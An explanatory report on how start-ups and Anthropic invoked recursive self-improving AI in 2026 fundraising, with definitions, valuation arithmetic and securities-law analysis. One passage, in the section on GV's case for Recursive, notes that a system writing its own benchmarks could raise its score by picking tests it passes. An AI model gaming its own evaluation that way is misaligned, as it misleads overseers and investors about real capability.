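# Claims of self-improving AI in fundraising: the evidence and how forecasters should weigh it

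## What is a company claiming when it says AI will improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it interested only a small circle of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists. In 2026 companies began presenting the idea to investors. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came out in June as the company prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, Fortune (2026) reported. A month earlier, a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). People use the phrase to mean very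 different things, including what already happens every day at AI companies and a machine that nobody has yet built.

### The loop

To make a new model, a company's staff write the code that trains it, think of changes that might improve it, test those changes on small models, and put whatever worked into one large, expensive training run. An existing model can do parts of this work, such as writing the code, running an experiment that a researcher has described, or proposing an experiment of its own. If its help makes the next model better at this work, that model gives more help with the one after it.

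One of Anthropic's routine tests covers a small part of the self-improvement loop. At each release, staff give the new model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not carry over to real training runs. Staff also set the goal, and Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

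### From Good to the rival definitions of 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for self-improving machines in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later identified a premise that such an argument needs, the proportionality thesis, which holds that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain in intelligence instead brings a smaller gain in design ability, the improvements can dwindle. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects passages from 28 publications, including these two. Most of the terms in that collection were used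 only by the person who coined them.

The term "recursive self-improvement" caught on largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In a 2007 book chapter, he described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process that improves itself should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway rise, with almost no chance of anything in between. Readers objected that chip engineers already used computers to design chips, so the steady improvement of chips was recursive too. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much later the next chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. He admitted he could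 not say, since he did not work at Intel. It is still a good question to ask an AI company, because knowing that a tool was used to make its successor reveals very little about how much the successor depended on it.

Two definitions from 2026 differ on whether AI must do the work without people. Favaro and Clark reserve the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that the world is not there yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the term muddled and replace it with *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even though the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. People may still be doing some of the work when this happens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*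 (2026) uses "RSI" very loosely, applying it even where humans do almost all of the work and the gains soon fade.

"Intelligence explosion" loosely means a rapid, runaway rise in capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a stricter sense, for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, as they do in certain equations. If a system's rate of improvement is proportional to its present capability *A*, growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional to *A* raised to a power greater than one, capability reaches infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also describes cases in between, such as a rate proportional to *A* times its own logarithm, where growth eventually outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Hardly anyone in the field expects a real infinity, because the equations would stop fitting first.

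Speakers easily switch between these senses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses RSI to mean AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Anthropic said it was beginning to see. It also reports Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily mistake early signs of faster research for early signs of a model training its successor. Clark has since distinguished "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speed-up in labs' productivity, from "maximalist" RSI, in which the AI designs its successor alone.

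### Six claims

It helps to break the phrase into six separate claims, in rising order of ambition:

1. The company's researchers use AI in their work.
2. Those researchers produce more.
3. AI progress as a whole runs faster as a result.
4. AI builds its own successor without people.
5. The acceleration sustains itself with researchers and computing power held fixed.
6. Investors in this company, at the price they paid, make a profit.

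None of these claims entails the next. Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026 is good evidence that its staff use AI. It doesn't show how much more they produce, because checking the AI's work can use up the time saved, and AI can write a lot of code that nobody needed. Anthropic's figures on output make some gain hard to doubt, but its size is much less certain. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has found that developers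 can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even if researchers do produce more, AI progress may speed up only a little, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model (an invented figure) and AI makes coding eight times faster, development takes 65% as long as before. The whole process then runs about 1.5 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would make it only 1.7 times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a new bottleneck. Experiments also need chips, however quickly someone writes the code. And research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. A rise in researchers'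 output might therefore only maintain the old pace. Clark's statement in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that progress "is going to speed up in coming years" is a larger claim than his company's figures on code can support by themselves.

Progress can speed up while people stay in charge throughout. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, AI does most of the development while humans choose the directions and judge the results. A test of research judgement suggests why people might remain. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won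 only about 20% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation may not lead to self-sustaining acceleration, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Replacing every researcher with a machine could speed up progress once, after which each further improvement would take more effort than the last and progress would slow back down. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Finding out whether the returns to research effort hold up requires measurement, because definitions can't settle it.

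Investors may not profit even if AI's acceleration becomes self-sustaining. The acceleration might be what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at the broad range of work that customers pay for. If the gains are broad, a rival may capture them, or competition may lower prices so that customers benefit instead. An investor can also be right about the technology and lose money by paying too much for the shares.

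The claims are ranked by ambition, but a higher claim does not always imply the lower ones. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first moment when machines can just barely keep a sector going without humans, "painstakingly limping along". An AI that built its successor this way would satisfy the fourth claim even if it worked more slowly than a human team. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a constant number of researchers, which need not be zero. A company can also earn its investors a good return by selling useful coding tools, even if none of the three claims before the last one comes true.

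### How AGI differs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability at which AI can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can do, though companies and contracts define it differently. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a way of getting from one level of ability to another. A company that promises one is not necessarily promising the other. Human researchers could produce AGI with little or no RSI, and a system could become excellent at AI research, where a computer can check many of the results, but remain mediocre at running a clinic or negotiating a contract. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other three are scaling up existing methods, new paradigms, and large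 collectives of AI agents.

### One sentence from a funding announcement

The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes Recursive Superintelligence's launch announcement from May 2026: "The fastest path to superintelligence will be realized by AI that recursively improves itself". This belongs with the fourth claim, AI that builds its successor without people, because of what the company means by "recursively". Its chief executive, Richard Socher, said in the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely* that asking an AI to make some other thing better is "just improvement", and that true recursion would require automating the entire process of coming up with research ideas, implementing them and validating them. DCVC's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by one of the investors, likewise describes AI that improves itself "without continuous input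 from human researchers". The announcement also promises "endless innovation", which comes close to claiming self-sustaining acceleration but doesn't, since innovation can continue forever at a steady or falling pace.

The sentence contains almost no forecast. It only compares routes, so it would be true even if the fastest route took fifty years or a competitor reached the end of it first. It has no date, no measure of success and no claim about profit. The company had published no concrete technical results at that point, so the announcement rested on an argument and the founders' records. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by the venture fund that co-led the round, summarizes the argument as "AI is code, and now AI can code", and says the loop can close when these two facts connect. This goes directly from the first claim to the fourth. But a model is also the product of data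 and a great deal of computing time, and people still choose the direction of the research at Anthropic, where AI already writes most of the code. Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is more useful because it can turn out wrong.

### The measures

A few measures come up often in testing these claims. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Experimental compute* is the computing power researchers spend on trials rather than the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a better method halves that compute. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold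 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Two measures track capability itself. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so models from different years can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so a score twice as high does not mean a model is twice as capable. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person rather than how long the model runs. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

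*Revenue* is what a company earned from sales over a stated period. *Run-rate revenue* is a recent stretch of sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if its sales over the past twelve months came to only $5 billion. A *valuation* is the price of one share in the latest deal multiplied by the number of shares, so a small group of buyers can set the figure for the whole company, and the company never receives most of that money. A company files an *S-1* with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The filing contains audited accounts and a list of risks, and investors can sue over material misstatements in it.

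## How does the promise of self-improving AI raise money?

In 2026 five start-ups raised a total of about $3.45 billion on the promise of AI that does research, in most cases starting with research on AI itself. None was selling a product when it announced the funding. With no sales to examine, investors had to value each company on its founders' records and on an argument about what would happen if the plan worked.

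### The rounds

A start-up's first substantial fundraising, called its seed round, usually raises a few million dollars, enough for a small team to build a first version of a product. Three of the five rounds below were seed rounds, and two of those raised more than $1 billion.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Staff | Product or result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
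| Ricursive Intelligence | January | $300 million | $4 billion | Lightspeed | — | No product; the founders had built a chip-design system at Google |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Sequoia, Lightspeed | — | None |
| Recursive Superintelligence | May | $650 million | $4.65 billion | GV, Greycroft | 25–30 | None; benchmark results came later |
| Mirendil | June | $200 million | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins | — | None |
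| Discovery Loop | December | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | 43 | No product; early results shown privately to a few companies |

Some of these figures are better supported than others. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet, confirms both the amount and the valuation for Recursive. Jeff Dean, Discovery Loop's chief executive and until August Google's best-known AI scientist, gives the amount and the lead investors in *Our Seed Round* (2026), but no valuation. The closest available figure is in Stanciuc (2026), *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, which mentions an August report of talks at around $10 billion. Mirendil's two main backers each published their reasons for investing but not the amount. Two news reports give the same amount: Dina (2026), *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, and SiliconANGLE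 (2026), *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI*. The valuations of Ricursive and Ineffable come from press coverage of their announcements.

*半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an October article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports two much higher valuations: Mirendil was in talks at $5 billion within three months of its $1 billion round, and Discovery Loop was seeking money at $50 billion. Talks only establish what someone has asked for, and Discovery Loop did not mention such a round in its December announcement.

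Huxiu also reports that the field raised more than $3 billion in the six months to mid-October and more than $5 billion since January, on a count it describes as incomplete. Ineffable, Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, which then stood at $1 billion, account for $2.95 billion of the six-month figure, and some smaller Chinese rounds supply the rest. The figure since January is harder to check, because Ricursive accounts for only $300 million of the additional $2 billion. The total also depends heavily on which companies are counted. AMI Labs, the start-up of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March, so including or excluding it would change the total by a fifth. A fair estimate is $3.45 billion for the five companies in the table and something over $5 billion for a loosely defined field.

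### A lead that compounds

In 2023, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained that April. The company wanted to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. If a good model helps to make the next one, the company with the best model improves fastest and its lead keeps growing. Hamid (2026) makes the same argument, that "better models do better research", in *Mirendil*, which explains Kleiner Perkins' investment.

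Compounding alone doesn't produce a growing lead, though. Suppose a leader doubles its capability every six months and a rival working alone doubles every twelve (both figures are invented). After three years the leader has improved 64-fold and the rival eightfold, so the leader is eight times ahead. If the rival can instead copy each of the leader's advances within six months, it stays one doubling behind, a constant gap of a factor of two. If AI then cuts the leader's doubling time to one month while copying still takes six, the gap widens to a factor of 64. An investor who accepts the argument is therefore betting that progress will speed up more than copying does.

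There is plenty of evidence that copying is quick, some of it from the start-ups themselves. Mirendil's co-founder Harsh Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research. He and Behnam Neyshabur left Anthropic in December 2025, and six months later they had $200 million to build such a system for others. Discovery Loop's four founders all came from Google. *Investing in Mirendil* (Bornstein and Aubakirova, 2026), written for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, adds the case of Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Cursor first relied on other companies' models, then built its own on top of freely available ones, and now trains models from scratch.

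The large laboratories, however, have begun to restrict how outsiders use their models. Dina reports that their terms of service bar outsiders from using the models to run this kind of loop, and Bornstein and Aubakirova note that Anthropic blocked advanced AI research in its Fable 5 release. If outsiders can't use the best models for AI research, copying takes longer. But departing staff still know how the internal systems work.

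Investors who fully believed Anthropic's 2023 deck should have refused to fund any newcomer in 2026. The start-ups' pitch assumes that the incumbents' lead matters very little now, but that a newcomer's lead will matter enormously once it has one. The usual defence is that the newcomers are pursuing a different method. GV writes that the industry needs "orthogonal S-curves", meaning new lines of technology with their own period of rapid growth, rather than more of the existing method. According to Huxiu, investors worry that ever larger training runs are bringing smaller gains, and regard self-improvement as the most radical candidate for what comes next. This position is coherent, but it also means that a still newer method could overtake Recursive or Ineffable in the same way. Anthropic's forecast concerned the cycles after 2026, so nobody can score it yet.

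Even a permanent lead in capability may earn a company little if customers will accept the second-best model. Suppose the leader's model does a job worth $100 to a customer, a rival's model does a version worth $90, and each costs $10 to run. Competition pushes the rival's price down towards $10, which leaves its customers $80 better off. The leader has to match that, so it can charge at most $20 and make a profit of $10.

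### Computing power in place of researchers

Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and each takes months to hire and more months to become useful. A company that could rent machines to do their work could grow as fast as it could pay for the machines. Recursive says its first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". Discovery Loop plans to have AI agents run thousands of experiments at once, and Dean writes that its 43 people already experiment on the scale of much larger organisations. An unnamed investor quoted by Huxiu says that research, once a cost that came before the product, may become the product itself.

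At an assumed salary of $200,000 each, 50,000 PhDs would earn $10 billion a year. If Recursive could keep that whole sum as profit, and the stock market valued the company at 25 times annual profit, it would be worth $250 billion. That would be a very large return on $4.65 billion, but it is only a quarter of the trillion dollars that people often have in mind when they imagine success. To reach a trillion, the machines would have to produce far more value than those salaries. They might, if they worked much faster than people or found things that people would not have found.

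A start-up would struggle to keep the whole sum. If computing power can replace researchers, any company with enough of it can have their equivalent, and the large laboratories have much more of it than a start-up. A team of 30 famous researchers would then lose one of its few advantages, the scarcity of its expertise. Suppose a drug company pays $100 million for a research programme, and AI cuts the cost to $20 million. A lone supplier could charge close to $100 million, but competition among three similar suppliers would push the price towards $20 million, and most of the saving would go to the drug company and perhaps its patients.

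Chipmakers gain whether or not self-improving AI works, which makes their investments harder to interpret. Nvidia invested in Recursive and Mirendil, and AMD invested in Recursive. The Next Web took this as a sign that the chipmakers expected the start-ups to become customers soon. If a chipmaker invests $100 million and the start-up spends it all on that chipmaker's products at a 60% margin, the chipmaker recovers $60 million and still holds its shares, so its stake has a net cost of $40 million. This discount disappears if chips are so scarce that another buyer would have taken them anyway. Still, a supplier can have good reason to invest at a price that a purely financial investor would refuse.

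### GV's case for Recursive

GV's statement on why it backed Recursive is the fullest that any financial investor in these companies has published. According to GV, Recursive's system is meant to identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own codebase by running its own experiments. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) adds that the experiments will cover the auxiliary programs around the model and the infrastructure for training and running it.

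Recursive plans to let its system write its own benchmarks, but the system could then raise its score by choosing tests it happens to pass, without becoming more useful. The company therefore needs an outside measure to tell whether the self-improvement loop is working. Amazon has since published three such results in a press release about a computing contract with Recursive. The company's automated research system set new records on NanoChat and NanoGPT Speedrun, contests to train small language models quickly, and on SOL-ExecBench, which tests how fast code runs on graphics chips. Huxiu wrote in October that Recursive still had no verifiable research results, which is hard to reconcile with records on public benchmarks. But these tasks are small and have a clear score, and good results on them don't establish that the system can choose a research direction or improve a model of commercial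 size.

GV also appeals to biology, noting that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and comparing building better minds to building aircraft that outpace birds. The brain proves that matter can think on very little power, but it doesn't show how long engineers will need to match it or which company will succeed.

Recursive also has eight founders with records at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Salesforce. One of them, Jeff Clune, wrote the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine paper with four people who now work at Recursive. The paper describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own program and keeps the versions that do well. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent improved the tools and instructions around its language model, but the model itself never changed. The paper is real evidence of competence in the field, but much weaker evidence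 that Recursive can solve the harder problem it is now working on.

GV says it has always regarded companies that define a category as "human capital companies at their core". Betting on people is normal for a venture firm at this stage, but it is odd when the thesis is that those people's work will be automated, unless the founders' skill matters most in the years before that happens. A bet on people also means that GV could have invested without believing the whole thesis, since eight well-known researchers may well produce something else of value.

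### Selling the loop to everyone else

Mirendil's backers make a more ordinary commercial argument. Bornstein and Aubakirova believe that most problems suited to AI are in the hands of people outside the big laboratories who know a particular field and have its data. Those people can't run serious AI research themselves. The laboratories have tools that would help, but little reason to sell them to possible competitors. Mirendil would sell a system that proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, interprets results and decides what to try next. In one of Dina's examples, a university biology department could build a model for finding drug targets without employing a machine-learning team.

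Such a system could find customers even if its rate of improvement soon levelled off. Hamid also makes the larger claim that whoever automates the loop will have something "capable of continually improving itself toward any goal you point it at". Both arguments support the same share price, and an investor needs to accept only one of them.

Bornstein and Aubakirova say that most major laboratories have already built some version of the product, and they are counting on those laboratories not to sell it. This is the weak point in their case, because a laboratory could quickly decide to sell it if Mirendil showed that the market was large. Customers would then have a choice of suppliers and would get more of the benefit.

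### What probability does $4.65 billion imply?

An investor doesn't need to think success likely in order to pay a high price. The lowest probability that justifies the price follows from a short calculation:

*required probability = price today × required growth ÷ value of today's shares if the company succeeds*

Take Recursive's $4.65 billion and suppose that success means a company worth $1 trillion. The company will have to issue new shares to pay for its growth, so assume that today's holders end up with half of it, or $500 billion. Suppose they want an average return of 20% a year for seven years, so their money has to grow by a factor of 1.2⁷ = 3.58. If failure leaves them with nothing, they need an expected value of $4.65 billion × 3.58 = $16.7 billion in seven years. Dividing by $500 billion gives a required probability of success of 3.3%. An investor could therefore make this bet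 while believing there was a 29 in 30 chance of losing everything.

All of the inputs are guesses, and the answer moves a long way when they change.

| Change to the assumptions | Required probability |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Failure still leaves today's holders with $3 billion | 2.7% |
| Success takes ten years | 5.8% |
| Today's holders keep a quarter of the company | 6.7% |
| Investors want 40% a year | 9.8% |
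| Success is worth $250 billion | 13% |
| Success is worth $100 billion | 33% |
| Success is worth $250 billion, holders keep a quarter, and investors want 30% a year | 47% |

Under the assumptions in the last row, somebody who paid $4.65 billion would need to think success about as likely as not. But the investors haven't published their assumptions, so an outsider can't tell from the price alone how likely they think success is.

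The same calculation can be used to compare companies. Under the original assumptions, Mirendil's $1 billion valuation requires a 0.7% probability of success, and the $5 billion in its reported talks would require 3.6%. Discovery Loop would need 7% at $10 billion and 36% at the $50 billion that Huxiu reports. A completed sale at $50 billion would therefore be much more informative than the rounds in the table, provided the buyers had no other reason to invest. Huxiu describes investors as using low early valuations to lock in a ticket to the final stage of AI development. That argument is weaker at five or ten times the price.

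The probability in the formula is the chance that Recursive itself pays off, which can be much lower than the chance that the technology works. If ten companies, including Recursive, are equally likely to be the one that profits from working technology, a 3.3% chance for Recursive implies a 33% chance that the technology works. If Recursive is the only serious contender and would certainly keep the profits, the same share price implies only a 3.3% chance that the technology works.

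This probability is also only a minimum. An investor who gave Recursive a 20% chance would gladly have paid $4.65 billion, and the announcement would have looked the same. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because it is hard to bet against a private company. Investors who think the idea is hopeless stay away, so the most hopeful ones set the price.

Venture funds can accept a low chance of success on each investment because they make many. With 20 independent investments, each with a 3.3% chance, a fund has a roughly even chance of at least one success. But investments in self-improving AI are not independent. If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop could all fail for the same reason. Some investors also have goals besides the highest return. Huxiu notes that a British government fund joined Ineffable's round and that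 state-backed funds are prominent in the Chinese rounds. A government that only wanted its money back could have invested in Recursive if it saw at least a 0.9% chance of success, and it might accept a lower chance to have such a company at home.

### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote an exception for AGI into their agreement. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system, and that OpenAI's board would decide when it had built one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

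In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could receive. Profit is easier to measure than the charter's definition, but a company could earn $100 billion from many narrow products, and a machine able to do almost any job could lose money for years if it cost too much to run. Neither definition requires AI to improve itself.

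Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one or none. The clause also makes Microsoft's investment of billions poor evidence that the company expected AGI soon, because AGI would have ended the access it was paying for. Microsoft had good reason to invest if it expected many profitable years before then.

Two later agreements removed most of the clause's effect. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft would still end once the panel confirmed AGI, but the companies removed that condition in April 2026. Even if OpenAI declares AGI, its payments will now continue until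 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft will keep its licence until 2032, though no longer exclusively.

### How belief pays for progress

When investors believe a start-up's claim that it can build self-improving AI, their money can help make the claim true. The start-up can hire researchers and rent computing power to improve its models, and better models make it easier to raise the next round. Recursive has signed a $410 million contract with Amazon's cloud business, equal to nearly two-thirds of what it raised in May, though the cost is spread over several years. Enterprise DNA (2026), relying on a TechCrunch report, describes a similar deal between Mirendil and Google Cloud for more than $100 million. Belief also attracts people. Dean says Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within 24 hours of its launch, and more than 200 individuals invested, including LeCun and Geoffrey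 Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

The valuation arithmetic gives a rough estimate of this effect for one company. Under the original assumptions, each percentage point added to investors' estimate of the chance of success adds about $1.4 billion to Recursive's value. If the company sells 14% of itself in a round, as $650 million out of $4.65 billion suggests, that extra point brings in about $200 million more. If every additional $1 billion raises the true chance of success by half a percentage point, which is purely a guess, the $200 million raises it by a tenth of a point, or about a tenth of the increase in investors' estimate. For the true chance to rise by the full point, each $1 billion would have to add about five points, which is possible if a company is just short of the computing power it needs and very unlikely if the idea is wrong.

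The effect is larger for the field than for any one company. Spending by five start-ups, and far larger spending by the big laboratories, raises the chance that somebody succeeds. It also gives each company better-equipped competitors, so the investors in any one of them may be no better off. If a few disappointing results lower investors' hopes, however, the companies can afford fewer experiments, and progress slows whether or not the original idea was sound.

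A successful funding round pays for more researchers and computing power, so faster progress afterwards need not be self-sustaining. If a start-up raises $1 billion and then improves its models faster, the reason may simply be that the money paid for more experiments.

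## What is a company's own statement worth as evidence?

A company raising money has an obvious reason to say its AI will soon improve itself, but the statement may still be true. A forecaster needs to know how much less likely the company would have been to say so if it were false.

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here are two invented cases:

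- A start-up says its AI will soon improve itself. It would say so with 95% probability if this were true and 80% if it were false, so the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2.
- An independent tester with full access says the same. The probabilities are 60% and 10%, so the ratio is 6.

Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should move to about 12% after the start-up's statement and to 40% after the tester's. If a company would make a statement whether or not it were true, the ratio is close to 1 and the statement should hardly change anyone's estimate.

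### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their best-known example, only the sender knows the truth, which is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to guess the number as closely as possible, while the sender wants the guess to be a little too high.

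Suppose the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. It can't credibly report the exact number, because the receiver would expect exaggeration and mark the number down, and the sender would then exaggerate more. The most it can convey is whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver guesses 0.15 if told "below" and 0.65 if told "above". A sender whose true number is 0.2 would like a guess of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. If the sender wants the guess to be too high by 0.25 or more, the receiver can learn nothing from any message.

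A start-up selling shares usually wants investors to rate its prospects as highly as possible, which biases its statements. Those statements still tend to carry some information, because founders have reputations to protect and expect to raise money again.

A *costly signal* can be more informative. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers learn something from a degree even if the courses teach nothing useful, because less able people find the degree harder to get. The signal has to be harder to send for someone whose claim is false, so expense alone isn't enough. Recursive signed a $410 million computing contract, but it would need chips for its experiments whether or not they were likely to succeed. Its records on public benchmarks are better evidence, at least about the benchmarks, because a company without a working system would have struggled to set those records.

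### The price of being wrong

Companies make claims about self-improvement in several settings, and a false claim costs much more in some than in others.

| Setting | Legal risk of a false claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Press interview | Low, unless the speaker knowingly misled investors | Anyone, but there is often little to check |
| Blog post | Also low, though lawyers can read it first | Outsiders, if it gives figures |
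| Private pitch | Moderate: investors can sue and prosecutors can bring charges | Investors who ask for data; outsiders rarely see it |
| S-1 | High: the company can be liable even for an honest mistake | Auditors for the accounts, banks, the regulator's staff and buyers' lawyers |

In the United States, the general ban on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, can reach all four settings. An investor who sues under it has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers an S-1, is much stricter. A buyer needs to show only that the document misstated something that would matter to a reasonable investor, or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled. Good faith is not a defense for the company, though its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing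 that they investigated with reasonable care. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that the regulator does not vouch for the document.

In 1995 Congress protected public companies from most private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, provided they attach meaningful warnings or don't know the forecast to be false. The protection does not cover initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a newly listed company has no history of public reports to help buyers judge its forecasts. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an S-1 if specific warnings surround it, which is one reason S-1s list so many risks. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out wrong, though a company can be liable if it hides facts about the basis for that opinion.

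Courts also dismiss legal claims based on *puffery*, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Forecasters usually can't score such vague statements either. Recursive's statement that self-improving AI offers the fastest route to superintelligence would probably count as puffery. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code would not, because it gives a figure that could be wrong.

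The best-known enforcement cases over AI concern claims about what a product already did. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, and the SEC found it had not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege that he described purchases as automated when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand. A promise that AI will build its successor by 2028 is much harder to prosecute, because the government would have to show that the speaker didn't believe it.

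Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind has credited recursive self-improvement (RSI) for the company's faster model releases. The claim is about the past, so it could be false, and shareholders of Google's parent company could in principle sue over it. But RSI has so many meanings that almost any use of AI in research would make the remark defensible. A company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller. The remark therefore gives little idea of how much faster the technology is improving.

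### A warning three days after a filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. Favaro and Clark's essay on AI that builds itself came out on 4 June. The Miami Herald told investors that this timing made the essay's warning harder to interpret, and that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing of its own. Anthropic's offering in November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

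There is a good case that the essay was marketing. A company that warns its technology may become too powerful also tells prospective shareholders that the technology is powerful. The accompanying request committed Anthropic to very little. The Miami Herald quotes it as saying the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which is weaker than the industrywide pause that Fortune described the company as urging. Anthropic could ask for that option and carry on working. Any limits that governments did impose might also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

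The S-1 gives this case more support. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read it closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic offered investors in October the same thing it had warned the public about in June.

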